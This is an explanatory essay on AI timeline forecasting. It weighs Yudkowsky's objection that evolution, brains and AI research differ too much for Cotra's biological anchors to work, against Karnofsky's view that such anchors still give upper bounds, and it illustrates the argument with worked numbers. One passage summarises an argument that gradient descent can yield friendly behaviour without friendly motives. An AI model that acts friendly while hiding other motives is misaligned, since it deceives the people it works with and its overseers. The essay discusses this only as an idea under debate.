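# Is "A and B Are Very Different" a Valid Objection to Analogies in AI Timeline Estimates?

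## The dispute and the forecast it concerns

Some estimates of when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive rest on an analogy. The forecaster infers what future AI (the target) will require from a system people already know something about (the source), such as the human brain, biological evolution or an earlier technology. Critics often object that the source and target are very different, and people who work on these forecasts disagree about how much weight that objection deserves.

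A short version of the disagreement appeared in December 2021 in the comments under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The post defended *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra usually known as Bio Anchors, against the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that such biological forecasts do not work. One commenter thought Karnofsky had missed the point. The commenter read Yudkowsky as saying that evolution and human research both search a space of possible solutions but take fundamentally different paths through it, partly because researchers have insights and can build on them. Anyone who wants to use one path to predict the other must therefore first show that the two are connected. The commenter conceded that simulating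 the whole of evolution in enough detail, if someone could do it, would be one way to get human-level AI, so the resources required would set an upper limit on what human research needs. But those resources are so vast, and the necessary level of detail so unclear, that the commenter saw no use for this limit in estimating dates.

Karnofsky replied that evolution was a minor part of the report and served mainly as an upper limit, and that even this enormous number implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. More generally, he did not see "A and B are very different" as a knockdown counterargument to a guess that "B will require no more" compute than A did. He admitted that the comparisons were loose and involved a lot of guesswork, and that the argument needed some shared intuitions, which he thought reasonable.

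The words "no more" matter because the commenter was asking whether evolution can predict what AI research will need, while Karnofsky was claiming only that it can set an upper limit. They therefore disagree partly about what kind of conclusion the analogy was meant to support, and Bio Anchors contains more than one kind.

### What Bio Anchors measures

The report estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution's. Cotra has in mind something like economic growth rising from around 3% a year to around 30%. A single system could cause this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering.

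Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network rather than writing out the steps of a task for it. In training, the network makes an attempt, a procedure scores the attempt and adjusts the parameters slightly, and this cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The total arithmetic involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is called the training compute. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, the most of any training run in 2019 by Cotra's account, and cost around a million dollars.

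Quantities in this debate range so widely that writers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The difference between 10^23 and 10^26 is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. An error of a factor of two or three is small on this scale.

The forecast has two steps. Cotra first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and then estimates when some project could afford that much, given that methods improve. There is no direct evidence for the first step, because nobody has trained such a system, but one known process has produced general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes Cotra as treating the brain as a proof of concept and asking how much compute went into "training" it. That training could be counted from birth, for example, or from the first animals that had neurons. Cotra works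 with six such readings and calls each one a biological anchor.

### The six anchors

Two of the anchors estimate total training computation directly from biology. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra supposes that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying these gives 10^24 FLOP. She sets the anchor's median about a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, because she expects the AI systems that engineers build to need more computation than a growing child. AI systems of the time already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and a rough comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts suggested that ours cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture.

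The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, which Cotra dates to roughly 600 million years ago, or 10^16 seconds. She treats tiny worms as the typical ancestor and assumes about 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period, which is the figure in Part 3 of her report. She does not adjust this central estimate further, though she can think of reasons to lower it. In his reply, Karnofsky mentions a figure of 10^43 FLOP for evolution, which comes from Yudkowsky's essay, where an invented speaker defends it.

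The other four anchors borrow a smaller fact from biology and let machine learning supply the rest. Three of them, the neural network anchors, assume that a transformative system would need to run at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, to allow for engineers designing less efficient architectures than nature. Existing networks then suggest how many parameters such a system would have, and existing training runs suggest how many examples it would need to learn from. In symbols:

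Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the compute the system uses per second of its own experience, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants from a fitted trend, so that K × P^α is the number of training examples. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether one version of the system is doing better than another. This may be about one word for writing grammatical English, but it could be months or years for a skill like learning a new profession.

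In the long-horizon case, F is 10^16, H is one year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds), and P is 3 × 10^14. With Cotra's fitted values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, the number of examples is about 6 × 10^14 and the total is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Her median is 10^38. The two figures need not match exactly, because she uses a probability distribution for each input rather than multiplying central values. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, and the three neural network anchors differ only in its value.

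The genome anchor keeps the brain-based running speed and the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, so it did not have to search among the brains directly.

Cotra's medians and weights are as follows. A weight is her probability that the compute requirement falls roughly where that anchor puts it.

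| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain's running speed; median horizon about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's running speed; size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain's running speed; median horizon about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
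| Long-horizon neural network | Brain's running speed; median horizon about 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement exceeds the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is ten times the 10^27 given above because Cotra corrected for the fact that nobody had yet built a transformative system. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have built one by then, since the money at stake was so large compared with the cost. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 and lowered the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This had a large effect only on the lifetime anchor, which lost about 30% of its probability.

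She began by judging how much compute would be enough, rather than scoring the six anchors separately and adding them up. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would suffice, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would. The evolution anchor's 10% weight is the difference between those two figures. She tried to say where the requirement is most likely to fall only for the lower part of the distribution.

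### From compute to a date

To convert a compute requirement into a year, a forecaster must project three trends, which Epoch AI lists as better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, while the other two increase the compute a project can buy. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Karnofsky describes the projected date as the point when AI developers can spend as much as the training would cost.

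The trends matter so much because the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP was unaffordable in 2020. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra calls optimistic for that year, it would have cost about 3 × 10^17 dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Even a project with a trillion dollars to spend would have to wait until better chips and algorithms together had cut that cost by a factor of about 300,000.

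A mistake in the biology therefore affects the forecast date less than the size of the mistake suggests. If, for illustration, the three trends together made ten times as much training feasible every three years, a requirement that was a thousand times too high would make the forecast nine years late, which is still a serious error for anyone planning around the date.

Cotra ran the calculation over the whole distribution to get the probability, for each year, that some project could afford the necessary compute. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the forecast had a median of about 2050 and gave a probability of roughly 15% by 2036. Karnofsky's summary gives slightly different figures, with even odds by about 2055 and roughly 80%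 by 2100. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, credits the forecast's emphasis on compute but also examines what went wrong.

Strictly speaking, these are probabilities that the compute will be affordable. A developer might have the compute but lack the data or training environments, which would make the forecast date too early. Someone might also find a cheaper route, which would make it too late. In passages Karnofsky quotes from her report, Cotra expects the first error to dominate in the near term and the second in the long term, and she treats the output as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI will come. Karnofsky prefers to present the framework to sceptics as a way of bounding the date.

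### Point estimates and bounds

Let A be the compute that the source used and C the compute that transformative AI will need. An analogy between them can support three different claims:

- A **point estimate** says that C is close to A, or close to A after some stated adjustment. An error in either direction counts against it.
- An **upper bound** says that C is no more than A. It survives if C turns out to be a millionth of A, though by then it may be too loose to be useful.
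- A **lower bound** says that C is no less than A. It survives if C turns out to be far larger.

Forecasters rarely claim certainty for a bound. A soft bound has a stated confidence level. For example, Cotra gives a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, would be enough.

Bio Anchors mixes these claims. The neural network anchors are closest to point estimates, with wide uncertainty on both sides. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a distribution with its median at the anchor and a long tail towards smaller amounts of computation, which makes it more like an upper bound. She skewed the lifetime anchor the other way, with its median at a thousand times a child's computation and a long tail towards larger amounts. A forecaster more confident than she was that engineers cannot match a child's efficiency could treat the child's computation, 10^24 FLOP, as a lower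 bound.

If the target turns out to require far fewer resources than the source, the point estimate and the lower bound are wrong, but the upper bound still holds. The objection that the two systems are very different may therefore be good against one of these claims but poor against another.

There are three views of that reply. Yudkowsky and the commenter who defended his case hold that evolution, brains and AI research use computation so differently that a forecaster can learn nothing useful about one from a figure for another. Karnofsky holds that an upper bound still holds despite most such differences, because human researchers can probably use computation at least as well as evolution did. The third view is that a difference doesn't count against an analogy until the critic shows that it changes the quantity the forecaster is inferring, and in which direction.

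## The case that the differences defeat the comparison

Yudkowsky set out his objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue. In it he argues with people who use facts about biology to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across the full range of tasks. They include the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and finally "OpenPhil", who stands in for Cotra and her colleagues. Yudkowsky made up nearly all of their lines, so the dialogue is better evidence of what he thinks than of how they would have replied. He tells them all much the same thing, that they have worked hard on a number that is irrelevant to when AGI will arrive.

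### What a forecaster would need to know

On his account, the date when somebody builds AGI depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which rises over time along a line that forecasters can graph;
- knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which also rises, but which nobody knows how to measure;
- the computing power that AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which he thinks we know almost nothing.

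In symbols, let H(t) be the compute a project can get in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge that year, and R(K) the compute needed to build AGI with that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H rises over time and R falls as knowledge grows, so H should eventually reach R. That is enough for Yudkowsky to predict that AGI will come, but to predict when, a forecaster also needs to know how high R is now and how fast it is falling. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing today's minimum.

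Biology doesn't supply K or R. The brain is a single example of general intelligence, and evolution produced it by methods quite unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky compares a forecaster who relies on biology to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it's easier to see there.

His own rough figures suggest how much R can change. He says that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had no way to get AGI with fewer operations than the 10^43 needed for an evolutionary tournament among programs. Researchers today know about gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters slightly after each attempt, and he estimates that it cuts the requirement by a factor of ten billion. If he is even roughly right, the requirement fell that far while the biological figure stayed the same.

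Bio Anchors allows for growing knowledge, since Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that any steady rate could describe this growth, and he tested Cotra's on the past. Her rate implies that the requirement fell about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so someone with fifty times the compute but only 2006 techniques should have been able to reproduce any deep learning result of 2021. He found this hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. Cotra replied in the comments that her definition gives a strong team two to five years to work out how to use the compute. Under that definition, she thought a team with significantly more compute could have matched the Go program AlphaGo several years early, though she wasn't sure how much more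 it would have needed.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended the attention to hardware. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thought a forecaster who works from inputs should model compute most carefully. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant amount of labour doesn't keep algorithms constant, because labour determines how fast they improve.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reported some measured evidence from chess in the same thread. He compared Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software would have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software matters much more for playing at the 2015 standard, because old programs gain so little from extra compute. So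 hardware is a good guide to progress until the known methods stop improving. After that, the forecaster needs to know when someone will find a better method, as Yudkowsky says, and the biological figures don't help predict that.

### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters can't infer how much computation AGI will need from how much the brain uses. If the inference were valid simply because both use the same resource, it would also work for power, and it plainly doesn't. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will also run on 20 watts, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

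An obvious reply is that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Neurons use energy from food to pump ions across their membranes, while chips pass electricity through transistors. Yudkowsky agrees, and says that AGI will differ just as much from brains in how it uses computation. In his view, the compute comparison seems more reasonable only because people know how brains and chips use energy, but not how brains or future AGI use computation.

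The blogger Scott Alexander offers a similar parody in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his review of the dispute. In it, a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the moon already travels through space, estimates its diameter, and looks up how fast ships are growing. He concludes that space travel will begin when ships are as big as the moon.

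Karnofsky's answer in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* was to describe a world in which he would take a power comparison seriously. It would have these features:

- People could measure the power that a system uses for meaningful computation, leaving out waste.
- AI performance improved systematically as that power rose.
- AI systems had only recently come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
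- They had only recently begun to succeed at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to reduce to explicit rules.
- They had seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around the time they used insect-like amounts of power.
- No other measure did the same job better.

Power fails the last condition because extra power is useful mainly for doing more computation, which a forecaster can count directly. Karnofsky thinks compute fits the description. He also thinks scientists are more likely to come near the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware.

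I think that's a successful reply to the 20-watt argument, which only works if compute and power are on an equal footing.

Developers who train a network with more compute usually get a better network, but they gain nothing by making the same calculation use more electricity. Alexander's Victorian has the same problem as someone making an estimate based on electricity use, because nobody had found that larger ships got closer to space.

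The reply shows that compute is a sensible quantity to compare, but not that the two amounts should be close. Some of the conditions are also hard to check. Alexander reports that Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy put the brain's useful computation between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, a 10,000-fold range. The problem is worse for evolution, because nobody knows how much of the computation in all those nervous systems helped to produce human intelligence. Checking the insect condition means judging when a program is as capable as an insect. Cotra thought that AlphaStar, which uses about as much compute as a honeybee when it runs, was also about as impressive as one. Alexander asks what the two are supposed to be impressive at.

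Whether more compute improves performance also depends on what researchers know. Yudkowsky recalls the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest in which the winning entry of 2007 averaged the results of 107 models. Its makers had enough compute to train all 107, but nobody then had a standard way to get better results by putting that compute into one larger model. Compute became a good guide to performance only once researchers had methods that could use it. Karnofsky can fairly say that deep learning is such a method, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would keep improving all the way to AGI.

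### The unknown key and the unknown lock

A forecaster might admit to not knowing how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will, and still centre an estimate of AGI's computing needs on the brain's figure, with wide margins. Yudkowsky answers that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". The brain's figure is evidence about AGI's needs only if learning it would change the forecaster's probabilities for them. That takes some belief connecting the two, which ignorance about both doesn't provide. Wider margins don't help, because the brain's figure still sets the middle of the estimate.

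Yudkowsky also expects that if somebody explained exactly how brains and the first AGI use computation, the two would look so different that comparing them would seem futile, as it already does for energy. He argues that anyone who can predict that more knowledge would change their mind in a particular direction should change it now.

He is right that ignorance can't create a correlation, but his prediction about what the forecaster would learn is easier to reject. A forecaster who expects to discover that brains and neural networks handle vision or language in similar ways has no reason to give up the comparison in advance.

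Yudkowsky also claims to know more about the key and the lock than the proverb suggests. Earlier in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he is confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind as powerful as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in a billion sequential steps. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. Transistors are also more precise than synapses. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He thinks evolution is very unlikely to have done much better with the software for general intelligence, which is far newer than neurons.

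If these arguments work, they use differences between brains and computers to show that C could be lower than A. Yudkowsky claims only that this is possible with enough knowledge. He says that the first AGI might use more or less hardware than a human brain, and that we can't even call the two outcomes equally likely. But if the arguments work, a forecaster can still learn something about one system from a very different one, provided the forecaster knows whether the differences raise or lower the estimate.

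### Why the evolutionary figure looked too high

The speaker from 2006 concludes that AGI isn't coming soon, based on a figure of 10^43 operations for evolution. Another invented character, Humbali, wants to use this number as a median, arguing that an unknown error is equally likely to lie in either direction.

Yudkowsky says he could tell at the time that the number was too high. Repeating evolution was appealing because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so almost any good idea would reduce the computation needed. People seldom lose knowledge, and researchers look for the method that needs the least computation. He claims to have foreseen that there would be a more efficient method, but not that it would be gradient descent.

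This is a good reason to reject 10^43 as a median. It is an equally good reason to accept it as an upper bound, because if a figure is predictably too high, the true one is probably lower. Yudkowsky's 1960 example supports the same conclusion. In that example, the evolutionary figure is the compute people would need to build AGI if they knew almost nothing about how to do it, and he thinks the amount falls as they learn more. Karnofsky accepts the criticism of 10^43 as a median but not the claim that the number is irrelevant. He suspects that the 2006 forecaster may have meant it as a soft upper bound.

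Yudkowsky has his OpenPhil character raise this difficulty about the forecast for 2050. If Cotra's path to AGI would work with about as much compute as she estimates, her forecast is a soft upper bound and may well be too late. If AGI could need far more, her forecast isn't a reliable upper bound, but then Yudkowsky can't call it predictably too late. He concedes that this objection has some merit and separates two claims: that we can learn very little from biological estimates about when AGI will arrive, and that Cotra's dates are too late, which he believes because of his own model of AI progress. That position is consistent, but it doesn't undo his argument about the evolutionary figure, which is still a reason to expect AGI to need less compute.

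For forecasters who insist on using biology, he suggests keeping in mind both the computation it took to evolve brains and the computation it takes to run one. As knowledge grows, the computation required for AI should fall from the first figure towards the second. He calls both figures bad anchors, and recommends the exercise only because it makes people notice that the requirement is moving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasts, replied that Bio Anchors already does this with its lifetime and evolution anchors, though he agreed that Cotra had made the requirement fall too slowly.

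### Who has to show a connection

Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment, sided with Yudkowsky in a comment on Karnofsky's post and put the burden of proof on forecasters to connect the two paths.

Jacob Cannell, replying to Shimi, thought the burden of proof lay more with the other side. He wasn't surprised that the paths differ, since even a second run of biological evolution from slightly different conditions would take a different path. He thought the important point was that researchers know about the products of evolution and learn from them. Deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse engineer the brain, and the AI company DeepMind has done this explicitly. Cannell also disputed Yudkowsky's claims about how inefficient biology is. He found more merit in Yudkowsky's argument that Bio Anchors gives too much weight to scaling up existing models and too little to finding methods that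 scale better.

Shimi answered that DeepMind's borrowing doesn't make its research resemble evolution. People who study a brain and copy an idea from it are using insight, which evolution lacks.

Both have a point, because they discuss different connections. Cannell's examples link brains to neural networks, which gives some support to anchors based on the brain, such as its running speed. They don't show that research and evolution search in the same way, so they give little support to the evolution anchor as a point estimate. They do support it as an upper bound, since people who can copy part of a finished design should need less searching than the process that had to find it. Shimi's demand is therefore fair to anyone who says that AI research will need about as much computation as evolution did. Someone who says it will need no more than that has to show only that researchers can search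 at least as efficiently as evolution, by whatever path.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky returned to these differences in 2025 with Nate Soares. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares natural selection with gradient descent in more detail than the 2021 essay. It is mainly about what AI systems will come to value, and it doesn't estimate when they will arrive.

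The central difference between natural selection and gradient descent is how much information each can store. Natural selection had to fit its results into a genome of about 750 megabytes, and could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this affects which solutions the two processes find. Our ancestors did better if they seemed like good friends, and with so little room in the genome, the simplest way to make them seem that way was often to make them actually good friends. A model's parameters can hold an enormous number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent can produce friendly behaviour without friendly motives.

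That is an argument about what kind of mind training produces, and it could be right without changing the amount of compute required. If the difference in storage does affect the compute, it probably lowers the requirement, since gradient descent learns more from each step. A footnote mentions an advantage of natural selection, which can try out whole new ways to build an organism, while gradient descent fills in the details of a network whose structure is already fixed.

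The authors also use the comparison to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from that year, has 126 layers, which allow about 500 sequential steps for each word or part of a word it produces. Their "wild guess" is that such a model is mostly a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns. They expected the gap with humans to close eventually, but wrote that it was hard to say how and gave no date.

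In one remark that does bear on forecasting, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against ranking AI systems by comparing them to animals, for instance by saying that the language models of early 2023 had reached the insect or lizard stage. Their reason is that gradient descent is very different from natural selection, not that chips are different from cells. This counts against Karnofsky's insect condition, which relies on that kind of ranking, but it doesn't affect his stronger evidence that AI performance improves with compute.

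## The case that an upper bound survives most differences

Karnofsky published *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* in 2021, shortly before his reply to Yudkowsky. In it, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report and explained why he relied on it anyway.

He conceded that transformative AI almost certainly wouldn't arrive the way Bio Anchors models it, as the product of brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. He expected narrow AI systems to become useful first and attract money and users. The users would supply data, and people would learn what was holding the systems back, until some combination of systems could automate enough of science to transform the economy. He thought there might never be one giant training run, and that compute probably wasn't the only major obstacle.

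He contrasted the report with a climate model. As he understood it, climate modellers try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, so their result is a best guess at a particular number. Cotra left out factors that anyone could name in 2021 and were almost certain to matter, so her median year isn't a best guess in the same sense.

These concessions would seriously weaken a point estimate. But Karnofsky wanted to know how surprised he should be if transformative AI still hadn't arrived by a given year, and for that he could accept that developers would probably do something quite different from what Cotra modelled.

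### Any cheaper route

This argument comes from Cotra's report, in passages that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra considers one way to build transformative AI, which is to train a single enormous model with roughly the methods of 2020. She argues that by the time somebody can afford to do this, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by "that route or any cheaper route". The cheaper route might be a kind of AI that isn't based on modern machine learning, or many technologies that together transform the economy. Epoch AI likewise treats the date for the big-model route as a soft upper bound on the date for transformative AI, because the route relies unusually heavily on brute force.

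The argument is easier to check in symbols. Suppose there are n routes to transformative AI, and route i needs C_i FLOP of compute. Developers need only one of them, so the compute requirement is the smallest of these numbers:

C = min(C_1, C_2, …, C_n)

If someone discovers a further route that needs C_(n+1), the requirement becomes the smaller of C and C_(n+1). A new route can lower the requirement but can't raise it, because developers can ignore a route that needs more than C. A forecaster who knows that the first route works and how much it needs can therefore say that C is no more than C_1, even if all the other routes are unknown.

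The upper bound depends unusually little on knowing how AI will develop. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky says that if AGI arrives in 2040, its makers will have used a method that Cotra's team doesn't know how to carry out. He may be right, but if Cotra's method would also have worked, the makers would have had no need to choose one that required more compute.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working by 2050. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but a forecaster who modelled only one of them would say 30%. Cotra similarly concluded that if she had the big-model route right, her probabilities for transformative AI should be too low. The effect is smaller in practice because real routes share obstacles. For example, a long chip shortage would slow nearly all of them.

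Yudkowsky reasons in a similar way when he argues that Cotra's dates are too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would invent something better while they waited. The arrival date is again a minimum, here over those two routes. He and Cotra agree that developers will take the easiest route available, but he doesn't accept that she has found a route whose requirements anybody knows.

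### The two premises

To get an upper bound from evolution, a forecaster needs two premises:

1. **The costly route works.** A process that does about as much computation as evolution did can produce the kind of intelligence that transformative AI needs.
2. **People can use compute at least as well as evolution did.** They can set up a search that needs no more computation than evolution's to get there.

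Yudkowsky's most direct reply to the soft upper bound was to deny the first premise, though for a different route. He suspected that the architecture of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level if scaled up to the size of a human brain. It might behave as GPT-4 would, but not much better. He therefore called the assumption that this route would work tentative and probably false, and a route that doesn't work gives no upper bound, however much compute it uses. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to be enough either, but he thought something not too far from it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve the methods and training environments. He called this slightly modified version of the assumption tentative and probably true.

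That exchange is about the neural network anchors, whose first premise assumes that a particular engineering method will work. The evolution anchor's first premise has much better support, since evolution did produce human beings. The anchor could still be wrong if evolution relied on something that the count of 10^41 FLOP leaves out.

Cotra's confidence follows the same order. She gave 90% for the evolution anchor's amount of compute and thought someone could defend 75%, but couldn't see how to defend 50% or less. She gave 80% for the long-horizon anchor, but could see how someone might put it as low as a third.

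To support the second premise, she compares what researchers and evolution achieved with the same amount of computation. By her figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than all the nervous systems of our ancestors used in one second. If researchers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, probably tiny, jellyfish-like creatures. Researchers had also made substantial progress on object recognition and motor control with vastly less computation than evolution needed.

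A StarCraft program is hard to compare with a jellyfish, but the gap in computation is so large that the comparison doesn't need to be exact. A better criticism is that these are all tasks where researchers have succeeded, so they may make researchers seem more capable than they are in general. Cotra assumes that the evolution anchor is about an ability that was hard for natural selection to produce, such as learning new skills from little experience. She acknowledged that the models of 2020 had not clearly shown this ability. The evidence for the second premise was therefore strong for separate skills but weaker for this ability, which may matter most.

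She also argues from the size of the budget. An evolution-sized training run was almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond anything a developer could reasonably afford in 2020. It would leave room for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than existing ones, and for far more training data than current trends suggest such a model would need. Many experts were pessimistic about deep learning, but Cotra thought that most of them weren't considering runs this large, so their pessimism was compatible with her bound. That is a good reason not to treat their doubts as a refutation, but it gives less support to the claim that the run would succeed, because nobody has experience with runs that large.

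### The sign of a difference

Several differences between evolution and AI research may affect the compute requirement at once. If each one multiplies or divides the requirement by some factor, their effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

log10 C = log10 A + d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + …

A is the compute that evolution used, and each d is the effect of one difference on the compute AI needs, in orders of magnitude. A negative d lowers that requirement, and a positive d raises it. A holds as an upper bound if the d's add up to zero or less, but it holds as a point estimate only if they add up to about zero.

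A difference of −10 therefore gives the upper bound ten orders of magnitude to spare, but makes the point estimate wrong by a factor of ten billion. A difference of +10 makes the point estimate equally wrong, and it also makes the bound false unless other differences offset it. A critic who says only that evolution and AI research are very different is claiming that some of the d's may be large. To challenge the bound, the critic also needs a reason to think that the d's add up to a positive number.

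The differences that critics mention most often tend to be negative. For example, mutations occur at random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. Yudkowsky estimates that this saves a factor of ten billion, which is a d of −10.

Human insight probably has a negative sign too. In his comment on Karnofsky's reply, Shimi objects to the assumption that human research takes the same path as evolution, or a faster one, towards the same point. But he also says Yudkowsky argues that research should lead to more efficient AGIs than evolution did, partly because people have insights. If so, Yudkowsky's own argument supports the assumption that research is faster.

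Shimi also objects that the two processes may not aim at the same parts of the space of possible minds. A faster search doesn't help if it stays in a region with nothing of the right kind. But transformative AI doesn't have to resemble a human mind, and people can change where they look, so Shimi would need a reason to think that researchers would stay in the wrong region even with an enormous amount of compute.

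Another difference is that natural selection never favoured intelligence as such. Animals leave more descendants for all sorts of reasons, including thick fur and resistance to disease, and most of the computation in Cotra's estimate took place in creatures like worms. An engineer can test directly for the ability they want. Cotra mentions two ways this kind of control would reduce the computation needed. The number of animals alive at any time depended on how many their habitat could support, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival was also a noisy test, whereas developers could design environments that measure the behaviour they want much more cleanly. Both would make d more negative.

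Some differences are positive, such as any compute needed to simulate an environment, which evolution didn't have to do. Many familiar differences are negative, so a longer list of differences isn't automatically a stronger case against the bound, though the total could still be positive.

Whether a difference supports an upper bound also depends on where the bound comes from. If a forecaster used a child's computation, 10^24 FLOP, as an upper bound, the most obvious differences would be reasons to think AI needs more. Babies may be born with knowledge about faces, language and physical objects that an AI system would first have to learn. AI systems also learn more slowly than people. Cotra calculates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained on about 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on about 10,000. So a forecaster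 can consistently accept the upper bound from evolution and reject one from childhood.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let D be the sum of all the differences, so that

log10 C = log10 A + D

Nobody knows D, so suppose a forecaster represents it with a normal distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 6. The forecaster's best guess is then that AI research will need about a million times less compute than evolution did, but this guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a million either way. These numbers are only for illustration, although the mean isn't far from Cotra's view. Her weights put the middle of her distribution at very roughly 10^35 FLOP, about six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

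The upper bound holds if D is zero or less. Zero is one standard deviation above the mean, so the probability of this is about 84%. If the forecaster had instead used evolution's figure as a point estimate, and anything within one order of magnitude counted as correct, D would have to lie between −1 and +1, which has a probability of only about 8%. Both calculations assume the same difference between the two systems and the same ignorance about them.

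The next table keeps the standard deviation at 6 and changes the mean.

| Mean of D | Probability that the upper bound holds | Probability that the point estimate is within one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 98% | 2% |
| −6 | 84% | 8% |
| −3 | 69% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 13% |
| +3 | 31% | 12% |
| +6 | 16% | 8% |

The point estimate does equally well with a mean of −6 or +6, because its accuracy depends only on how far the target is from the source. Whether the bound holds depends on the direction of the difference. It holds only half the time when the mean is zero, and is more likely to fail than to hold when the mean is above zero.

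A critic can also weaken the bound by arguing for more uncertainty, without claiming a direction. If the mean stays at −6 but the standard deviation doubles to 12, the probability that the bound holds drops from 84% to 69%. With a standard deviation of 60, it would be only 54%. More uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%, but not below it while the mean is negative. So "very different" does weaken an upper bound if it convinces the forecaster to be less sure overall, but a critic who wants to show that the bound is probably false still has to argue for a positive mean.

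A normal distribution is a simplification here. Cotra's distribution for the evolution anchor used a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude on top of her uncertainty about the biology, with a longer tail toward lower compute. That shape makes sense if there are many possible routes and developers will use the least compute-intensive one they know. If both premises were certain, D could not be above zero. The first calculation's 16% chance that the bound fails therefore represents the chance that at least one premise is false.

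### From compute to a date

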